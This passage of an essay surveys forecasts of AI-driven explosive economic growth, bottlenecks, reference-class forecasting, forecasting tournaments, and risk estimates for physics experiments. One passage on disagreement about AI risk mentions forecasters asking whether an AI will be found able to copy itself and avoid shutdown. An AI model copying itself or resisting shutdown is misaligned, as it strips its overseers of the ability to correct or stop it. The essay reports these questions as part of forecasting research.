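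Karnofsky uses the long record more cautiously in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, which published both Davidson's report and Roodman's. He suggested that the past two centuries of steady growth might be a "blip" that AI would end, but he offered this as a reason to give forecasts of transformative AI a fair hearing, not as a forecast itself. That is about as much as the record can support, because it shows that growth can change enormously, but the case for another change depends on AI restoring the old feedback. Karnofsky adds in *AI Timelines* that outside economists reviewed Davidson's report but not Roodman's.

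### The case for 30 per cent, and against it

Growth could become explosive even if nobody had a new idea, provided that AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu modelled an economy with fixed technology that invests a share s of its output in ordinary machines and AI workers. It grows by more than 30 per cent a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They then estimated the cost from the computing power of the human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, matching it with 2023 chips would cost about $15,000, and an economy would need to invest about 20 per cent of its output, as rich countries have often done. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Chip prices were halving every two and a half years, and at that rate a tenfold difference would disappear in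 about eight years. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does.

More workers also don't necessarily make each person richer. Doubling the population and the number of factories would double output but leave income per person unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI doesn't speed up research, but they point out that most people could consume far more of the products that already exist.

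Another objection is that growth of 30 per cent a year is far outside anything on record. Even China, copying existing technologies, averaged only about 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018. Davidson replies that the same objection would have ruled out growth of 0.3 per cent before 1400 and of 3 per cent before 1900. His reply rebuts the claim that 30 per cent is impossible, but it gives no reason to expect 30 per cent instead of, say, 8.

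Governments might also hold AI back. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that allowed AI would gain so much wealth and military power. They cite England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s. Smugglers got machines, plans and people out anyway, and Parliament gave up in the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to keep a profitable technology from foreigners, but it is weaker evidence about whether a government could restrict one at home, as many have done with nuclear power.

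In 2021, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 per cent. He multiplied a chance of more than 30 per cent that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time by a chance of more than a third that explosive growth would follow. The 30 per cent figure predates ChatGPT, so the one-third figure is now more useful. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Both estimates are judgements rather than results of the equations.

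### Bottlenecks

The limit on how far AI can shorten adaptation also applies to production. If a process has ten steps that each take a day and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the process still takes a day, so it runs only ten times faster until something speeds up the tenth step.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that an economy's growth depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, so an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated all of production and all of research. Charles Jones now calls the tasks that hold back growth "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide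 what to compute.

How tight the limit is depends on whether more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that AI does most tasks at no cost and that all other resources move to the share f that it can't do. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number, further below zero the less one task can stand in for another. If f is 0.1 and no substitution is possible, the factor is 10, as in the example of the ten steps. If ρ is −1, which lies within the range of estimates for how well machines replace labour in the United States, the factor is 100. Either way growth is temporary, and its rate depends on how long the change takes.

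| Total rise in output | Yearly growth if it takes 10 years | If it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 26% | 8% |
| 100 times | 58% | 17% |

These are upper limits because they assume that AI work is free and unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

Some economists expect far less over the near term. Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) that Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would make the economy about 1 per cent more productive, and theirs about 7 per cent.

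Jones and Tonetti tried to measure the weak links from American history. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers had at theirs. Automation helped mainly by moving tasks from workers to these faster-improving machines. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept getting better machines for the tasks they had already automated, 87 per cent of the productivity growth that followed would not have happened.

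They then projected this history forward in two ways. If AI continues the pattern of the private economy as a whole, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, output becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation produces ideas that allow more automation, but output becomes infinite only when the last weak links disappear.

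These results are preliminary, and they depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in which year, because no statistical agency records this. The projections are also based on the pace of past automation, when each new machine took over a limited set of tasks and people had to design the next one. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism. The post puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 per cent in 2040, but its author expects at least 30 per cent by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

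The disagreement is therefore narrower than the forecasts suggest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of it to how seriously each side takes weak links, the missing steps that can hold up the rest. Economists who stress weak links don't necessarily doubt the technology. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly but to have only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. The optimists accept that weak links can hold up the rest, but they expect AI to take over the last steps soon after the others.

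History supports the economists' side of this argument when automation is partial, since bottlenecks have accompanied every earlier wave of it. But there is no precedent for machines that could do all the remaining work. Someone who forecasts slow growth even in that case needs a reason why people will still do some tasks, such as a law requiring a human judge or customers who want a human carer.

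### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI laboratories could meet the conditions for acceleration before the rest of the economy, because the AI they build could also do research. In a laboratory with a fixed number of chips where AI does all the research on AI software, doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Whether this keeps going depends on the ratio λ ÷ φ for AI software.

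At the economy-wide ratio of 0.32, the gains from software improvement shrink with each round. Doubling research effort makes the software 25 per cent more efficient. That allows 25 per cent more effort, which improves efficiency by another 7 per cent, and the total gain levels off at about 39 per cent. If the ratio were 1.2, doubling the effort would make the software 2.3 times as efficient, and every round would be larger than the last. The gains grow from round to round only if the ratio is above 1. This is a stricter condition than the one for the whole economy, where growing output also pays for more chips.

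AI software has improved much faster than technology in general. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates of how long image recognition software took to double in efficiency, 9 months and 16 months. The ratio also depends on how fast research effort was growing. If efficiency doubles every year while effort doubles every two years, the ratio is 2. If effort instead doubles every six months, the ratio is 0.5, and the feedback would die out once outside growth in effort stopped.

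The laboratories' own reports, such as Anthropic's figure of more than 80 per cent of merged code written by AI, are hard to translate into these terms. Suppose that writing code took half of its researchers' time and that AI has eliminated four-fifths of that work. Sixty per cent of the total work would remain, so research would run at most 1.7 times as fast. Experiments might slow it further, since they need the same scarce chips that run the AI researchers. Among programmers more widely, releases of finished software have risen far less than coding activity, which is what weak links would produce.

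The share of tasks automated can also rise for years with little effect on speed and then have a large effect. Under the ten-step arithmetic, automating 80 per cent of the work allows a fivefold speed-up, 90 per cent a tenfold one, and 99 per cent a hundredfold one. The last few percentage points are the hardest to judge from outside, and a company measuring its own automation decides what counts as a task. It would help more if laboratories published how long comparable research projects took before and after they adopted AI, how much computing power each used, and how often people had to step in.

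### Measurements that would decide the matter

Four quantities account for most of the disagreement.

| Quantity | Value that favours explosive growth | Value that favours slow acceleration or none |
|---|---|---|
| λ ÷ φ for AI software | Above 1 | Well below 1 |
| Share of essential tasks that only people can do | Falls close to zero | Stays at several per cent |
| How far one task can stand in for another (ρ) | Between −1 and 0 | Below −2 |
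| Cost of an AI worker, including any robot | Far below a person's wage | Near or above a person's wage |

The share of tasks left to people matters most. If it reaches zero, ρ no longer limits growth, because no human task remains to slow the others. Land, energy and the time experiments take could still limit it. The ratio for AI software matters more for timing. If it is above 1, the laboratories could produce AI that can do the remaining tasks long before economists' projections from past automation suggest.

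Growth statistics will give little early warning of explosive growth. Jones argues that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth accelerates, so several more years of 2 per cent growth would be compatible with either a later explosion or none. Davidson thought in 2021 that the absence of any sign of acceleration in economic data was a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years, but not beyond. Evidence from AI research itself should come sooner. If a laboratory kept its chips and human staff constant while its AI systems took over more of the work, and each improvement then arrived faster than the one before, the feedback would be self-sustaining. If improvements slowed whenever the supply of new chips did, the laboratory's progress would still depend on the rest of the economy.

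## How forecasts from precedent and from first principles have fared

Growth statistics can't yet show who is right about AI, but people have used the same methods to forecast things whose outcomes we now know. These include the cost of railways, the course of disputes, the food supply of the 1970s and the scores of AI systems on tests.

People often confuse three of these methods. A forecaster predicting the best score on a difficult AI test at the end of next year could use a base rate, by counting how often AI systems have mastered earlier tests within two years of their release. She could also extrapolate a trend, by extending the line through the scores so far, or build a causal model, by estimating how much computing power next year's systems will use and how much that will help them. Many people call both base rates and trends "the outside view", but a base rate misleads if the new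 case doesn't belong with the old ones, while a trend misleads if scores start to rise faster or slower than before.

### Large projects

Base rates have their best forecasting record in public construction. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared estimates with results for 2,062 projects in 104 countries, using data from 1927 to 2013. Average costs exceeded estimates for all eight types of project, including by 24 per cent for roads, 40 per cent for rail and 85 per cent for dams. New railways carried, on average, a third fewer passengers than planners expected. In four out of five projects, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs.

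The estimates also got no better over those 86 years. A base rate works well here because planners kept making the same error in the same direction, so a forecaster could measure it on old projects and correct for it on new ones. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) adds that most large projects are new to the city that builds them but use well-known technology.

Researchers have tested the correction separately, because a record of overruns doesn't prove that it works. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* reviews their results. One team calculated the correction from three-quarters of a set of 420 building projects in Turkey and used it to predict the final costs of the rest. The corrected forecasts were more accurate than conventional ones and were the best available before the design stage, but statistical models did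 better once designs existed.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that reference class forecasting predicted both cost and time better than the two most common alternatives across 56 construction projects. The most accurate reference class contained only projects by the same company. However, a study of 65 chemical projects concluded that the method suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. For infrastructure in Saudi Arabia, a model that predicted overruns from their past causes beat reference class forecasting.

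According to the review, 20 to 30 similar past projects are enough for a reference class, and Flyvbjerg's first class for bridges and tunnels had 34. It is harder to say which projects count as similar, so Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed 76 project managers about this in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*.

The favourable results need some discounting, partly because Oxford Global Projects, the consultancy that wrote the review, holds Flyvbjerg's database and advises governments on the method. Most of the tests also applied the correction to finished projects, so nobody could react to it. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, which describes itself as the first study of a real budgeting process that used reference classes, argues that trying to remove bias outright is futile. The Lucas critique also applies,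 because a planner who knows that officials will add 20 per cent to her estimate can lower it to keep the project alive. Flyvbjerg and Bester want independent audits, and rewards and penalties for forecasters, which would make this less tempting.

Base rates also help in political forecasting. The review describes a study of 399 forecasters in which training in probability improved accuracy. Using base rates and comparison classes contributed most to the improvement.

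### Disputes

Forecasters often have only a few loosely similar cases to work from. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether experts could use such cases better by following a procedure. Suppose an expert has to predict how a strike will end. She lists earlier disputes that resemble it, rates how similar each one is, and matches each outcome to a possible ending of the strike. Someone else then derives the forecast from her answers, so she can't drop an analogy whose conclusion she dislikes.

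In Green and Armstrong's study of eight conflicts, experts who relied on their own judgement predicted the decisions little better than chance. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, also tested game theorists, who did no better, and groups of students who played the parties to each conflict.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Experts using their own judgement | 32% |
| Game theorists | About a third |
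| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| The same, with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 62% |

Eight conflicts are a small sample, and the experts with several analogies and direct experience may have known more about the subject. Letting experts work together did not improve their forecasts.

The students' success matters for first-principles forecasting because they used no past cases. They took on each side's aims and saw what outcome resulted, which is closer to using a causal model than to using a precedent. Experts had expected to be more accurate than students whatever method each used. But role-play works because people can imitate other people, and nobody has shown that students could imitate a machine far more capable than themselves.

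### Atomic power and famine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had a causal argument for this, although the story is popular as a warning against trusting the past. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing protons at them. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but almost all protons missed, so the experiments used much more energy than they produced.

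Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in The Times and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would start two more. After 80 rounds of doubling, about 10^24 atoms would have reacted, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

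Rutherford's conclusion held only while every reaction needed a new particle from outside. That need was the basic parameter, and Szilard saw that a chain reaction could remove it. But he didn't know which element would work, and he could infer almost nothing about when anyone would find it. He spent years on the wrong elements, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, that there was no longer any need to keep it. That same month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. The first reactor ran four years later.

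Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, also reasoned from causes, and was wrong. *The Population Bomb* (1968) opens with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve in the 1970s. Ehrlich saw that population was growing fast and did not believe farmers could keep up. Population did keep growing, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 4.4 billion in 1980, but Ehrlich, like Malthus, was wrong about farming. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted new varieties. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, far fewer than he had predicted. Food production per person had been rising since the early 1950s, and extending that trend would have given a better forecast.

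Rutherford and Ehrlich were both reasoning about causes, so their stories do not discredit precedent and first principles respectively, as they are supposed to. Cleaner examples would not show which method forecasts better either, because people remember forecasts for how they turned out. Suppose that people make 100 claims that something without precedent is about to happen, and five come true. A sceptic who rejects all 100 is right 95 times, but will seem always wrong in a history of inventions, which includes only the five, and always right in a history of failed prophecies, which includes only the other 95. To compare the methods, someone has to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and then grade all of them.

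### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. By mid-2025, the institute could grade 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI.

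| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
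| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Rapid progress in language models probably explains all four surprises, so they are not independent. They are still strong evidence that skilled forecasters expected too little progress, since the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result about a one in 43 chance.

The domain experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

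Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

The institute attributes part of the rules' success to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result also combines all 38 questions, and the no-change rule can't have done well on the AI scores, which rose sharply. Even so, simple trends did as well as any other forecasts in the tournament, just as the trend in life expectancy had continued past the limits experts announced. Trend forecasts do worst at turning points, and few of those occur in three years.

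### Why sceptics and the concerned still disagree

The tournament also asked about human extinction. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts put the chance that AI would cause it by 2100 at 3 per cent on average, while superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so it doesn't show which group to believe.

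In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues examined why people disagree about the risk from AI. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other members of the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. For eight weeks in spring 2023, the two groups read, debated, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

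The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

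Both the sceptics and the concerned participants gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon the consequences would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over a thousand years were close, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned participants.

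Base rates explain part of the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans spread to new continents. Both groups were therefore arguing from precedent, but they used different reference classes. The sceptics' class covers many years, none of which included machines more capable than people. The concerned group used cases in which a more capable species arrived, but that species was always humans, and the mammals had not designed humans the way people design machines. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

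The best question they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would discover by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations, while a no would reassure the concerned, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

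Part of the reason that single questions move people so little is arithmetical. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks a question has a one-in-five chance of being answered yes. If a yes would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent, a no has to raise it to 29.7 per cent, because

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

The answer she thinks likely can't move her far, since she has already allowed for it.

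### More recent forecasts of AI

Experts apparently still underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. From results published after the survey closed, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is one test, but the error is in the same direction as in 2022.

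Another test of expert judgement against a trend will come at the end of 2026. METR measures the longest software task that an AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 1.5 hours as the longest task that AI could then complete 80 per cent of the time. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Both predictions imply a doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for the same measure, which would give about five and a half hours by then.

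*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Its authors based the scenario on a causal model in which AI speeds up AI research, and when they graded its early predictions, events had moved more slowly than it described. They still did well against other forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a survey in which 413 people predicted AI's progress in 2025. Three members of the group came 10th, 16th and 41st, although the post ranks only staff who agreed to share their names. They did particularly well on Cybench, a hacking test on which AI improved faster than most people expected, and on public interest in AI, which grew more slowly. They did worst on tests of programming and AI research, where they overestimated progress.

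These rankings provide little evidence about the causal model behind *AI 2027*. Over one year, a forecaster who extends current trends and one who expects AI to accelerate its own development will predict similar scores. The model's predictions differ from the trend mainly in later years, when it expects AI to do most of the research. Of the three methods, causal models therefore have the least evidence about their accuracy, with nothing comparable to the 2,062 projects or even the 38 tournament questions.

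A forecast can also miss because the test is faulty. One of the three overestimated how well models would score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59 per cent of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

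### From test scores to social effects

Someone could predict every AI test score correctly and still be wrong about jobs, growth or extinction, because the scores don't measure how fast AI will spread. Participants in the 2023 study found that progress in many AI abilities, and even AI's near-term economic effects, would do little to resolve their disagreement about catastrophe.

The tournament's errors suggest that forecasts of abilities and forecasts of effects may need different corrections. Forecasters underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests and overestimated progress on hydrogen prices and carbon capture, which depended on what people built and paid for. Six questions about two technologies can't establish a rule, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the same combination for AI itself. Bringing every AI forecast forward in response to the surprises of 2022 to 2025 assumes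 that social effects will keep pace with test scores.

More of the tournament's questions can be scored in 2030, including those on the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries and the share of American output from software and information services. These will test forecasts of AI's effects more directly than any questions scored so far.

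## Combining precedent with first-principles forecasts

A forecaster who has tested a precedent and built a causal model may get two very different probabilities for the same event. Probability theory offers a way to use both, starting from the chance that an argument is wrong. If she instead dropped the one she trusts less, she would lose any information it contains.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

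Suppose a scientific report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

chance of the event = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

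Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway is still about one in a billion, but the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, an error in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

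The second part can't come from the report, because no argument can fully account for the chance that it is itself wrong. Both numbers in that part have to come mainly from precedent. The chance of a flaw can be estimated from how often other arguments of the same kind are flawed. Ord and colleagues first cite retractions. Medical journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model put the rate at 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get roughly 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

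To estimate how likely an event is if the causal argument about it is flawed, a forecaster has to set the argument aside and rely mostly on how often such events have happened in similar cases. A mistake in a proof of safety, for example, doesn't show that something is dangerous, so she still needs the base rate to estimate the risk. Precedent is therefore worth keeping even when the causal argument looks much better.

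Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their calculations. Engineers lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its theory. He worked from the rate at which the planet loses heat, and nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat, so a colleague checking his work could have caught an arithmetic error but not this one.

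The correction matters most for extreme forecasts. With the numbers above, a risk estimate of 10 per cent would barely change, but an estimate close to 100 per cent would fall. Suppose a causal argument gives transformative AI a 99 per cent chance of arriving by some date, the argument has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and the historical record alone suggests 2 per cent. With these invented numbers, the forecast falls to 79.6 per cent.

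Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning could be wrong too. But even if there were a 90 per cent chance that people should take a report's figure at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would still rise to about one in 10 million.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Before the first atomic test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the air hot enough to fuse, the energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in 1946. The reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Where the facts were uncertain, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than anyone had reason to think. The losses still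 exceeded the gains at every temperature. According to the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, no self-sustaining chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

Precedent could add little because nobody knew of a case in which air had reached such temperatures, although the wartime project's official history appealed to the general stability of matter in the universe. The conclusion therefore rested almost entirely on the first-principles argument, which the paper did not claim was complete. The paper mentioned a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

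They gave no probability of disaster. Yet Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any calculation had produced that figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

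The two physicists may have been describing different parts of the formula. Bethe's answer concerns the chance of ignition if the argument is sound, which is practically zero. A figure like Compton's makes sense only as a judgement about the second part, the chance that the argument is flawed and ignition occurs. For instance, a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a three in 1,000 chance of ignition given a flaw would multiply to three in a million, but neither number appears in the 1946 calculation.

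The laboratory's later record is a reason not to put the chance of a flaw in the atmosphere calculation close to zero. In March 1954 its designers expected a bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the behaviour of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The atmosphere calculation was probably less vulnerable to this kind of error, because Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately erred on the side of overstating the danger. Castle Bravo still belongs in the reference class because experts who knew the stakes overlooked the most important process.

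### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists had much more precedent when people began to worry about particle colliders. One fear about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened at Brookhaven in New York State in 2000, was that it might create a "strangelet". This is a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the nuclei it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues argued from theory that this would require several unlikely conditions: strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to survive and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them.

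They also used the precedent of cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10^28 of these collisions were iron nuclei striking iron nuclei on the Moon's surface, and the Moon has survived.

This precedent's weak point is speed. A cosmic ray hits a stationary Moon, so whatever it creates flies onwards and might break up before it stops. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave their products almost at rest. Another group of physicists, Dar and colleagues, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Some slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode. Exploding stars are rare, so the group put the risk from RHIC below about two in a billion a year.

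That limit also fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm in a laboratory but decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues considered such assumptions contrived. "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions," they wrote, and they based their case on theory. Ord and colleagues objected that the two-in-a-billion figure took around 30 steps to derive. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk that the argument was meant to establish.

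In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) identified another flaw in arguments of this type. Nobody can observe that their own planet has been destroyed, so people would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common and the Earth had been lucky. They therefore used evidence that didn't depend on human survival in the same way. For example, the other planets from Mercury to Neptune are intact. The Earth also formed fairly late in the history of the universe. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that accelerators carry a risk below one in a trillion a year.

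The correction may itself be wrong. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that their argument contains a fundamental error, because we can't rule out planetary disasters in general from the date the Earth formed. The inference assumes that a disaster would sterilise a whole region of space, including places where planets had yet to form, and most of the proposed disasters would not do that.

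The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised fears of microscopic black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that a 2003 safety report relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate at once. Most physicists accept this theory, but nobody has observed the evaporation. The report's successor, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), relied mainly on cosmic rays. It calculated that they had already produced the equivalent of the collider's entire programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and a billion times on the Sun.

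The difference in speed mattered here too, so the case for safety combined several arguments.

| Possibility | Reason to expect no harm | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The collider makes black holes | They evaporate at once | Theory |
| They don't evaporate | Most would be electrically charged, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which are intact | Theory and precedent |
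| They don't evaporate and are neutral | Cosmic rays would have made them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and these stars are intact | Precedent |

Combining arguments helps because one may hold where another fails. If three independent arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million. But if there were also a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that undermined all three, the chance that all three failed would be slightly more than one in 1,000. A second argument therefore helps most when it relies on different assumptions from the first, which is a good reason to combine a theory with a precedent rather than with another theory.

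Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 report, cited a probability below 10^-40 at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure can only be the chance of disaster assuming the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate up to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one in 10,000 chance that the case for safety was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

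Critics of the LHC's safety case may have been too strict, since a stable, neutral, fast-growing black hole would still be speculative even if the argument against it contained an error. The LHC's safe operation since then does little to settle the question, because someone who put the risk at one in 1,000 would also have expected it to run safely.

### Mixing two forecasts of growth

The same formula works for ordinary probabilities. Suppose the question is whether the world economy will grow by more than 30 per cent in any year before 2060. All the numbers in this example are invented. A model based on the steady growth of the past 150 years gives a 2 per cent chance, while a causal model in which AI workers do research and growth pays for more of them gives 40 per cent. A forecaster who puts 70 per cent weight on the precedent and 30 per cent on the causal model gets

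0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%

| Weight on the precedent model | Weight on the causal model | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 13.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 21% |
| 30% | 70% | 28.6% |
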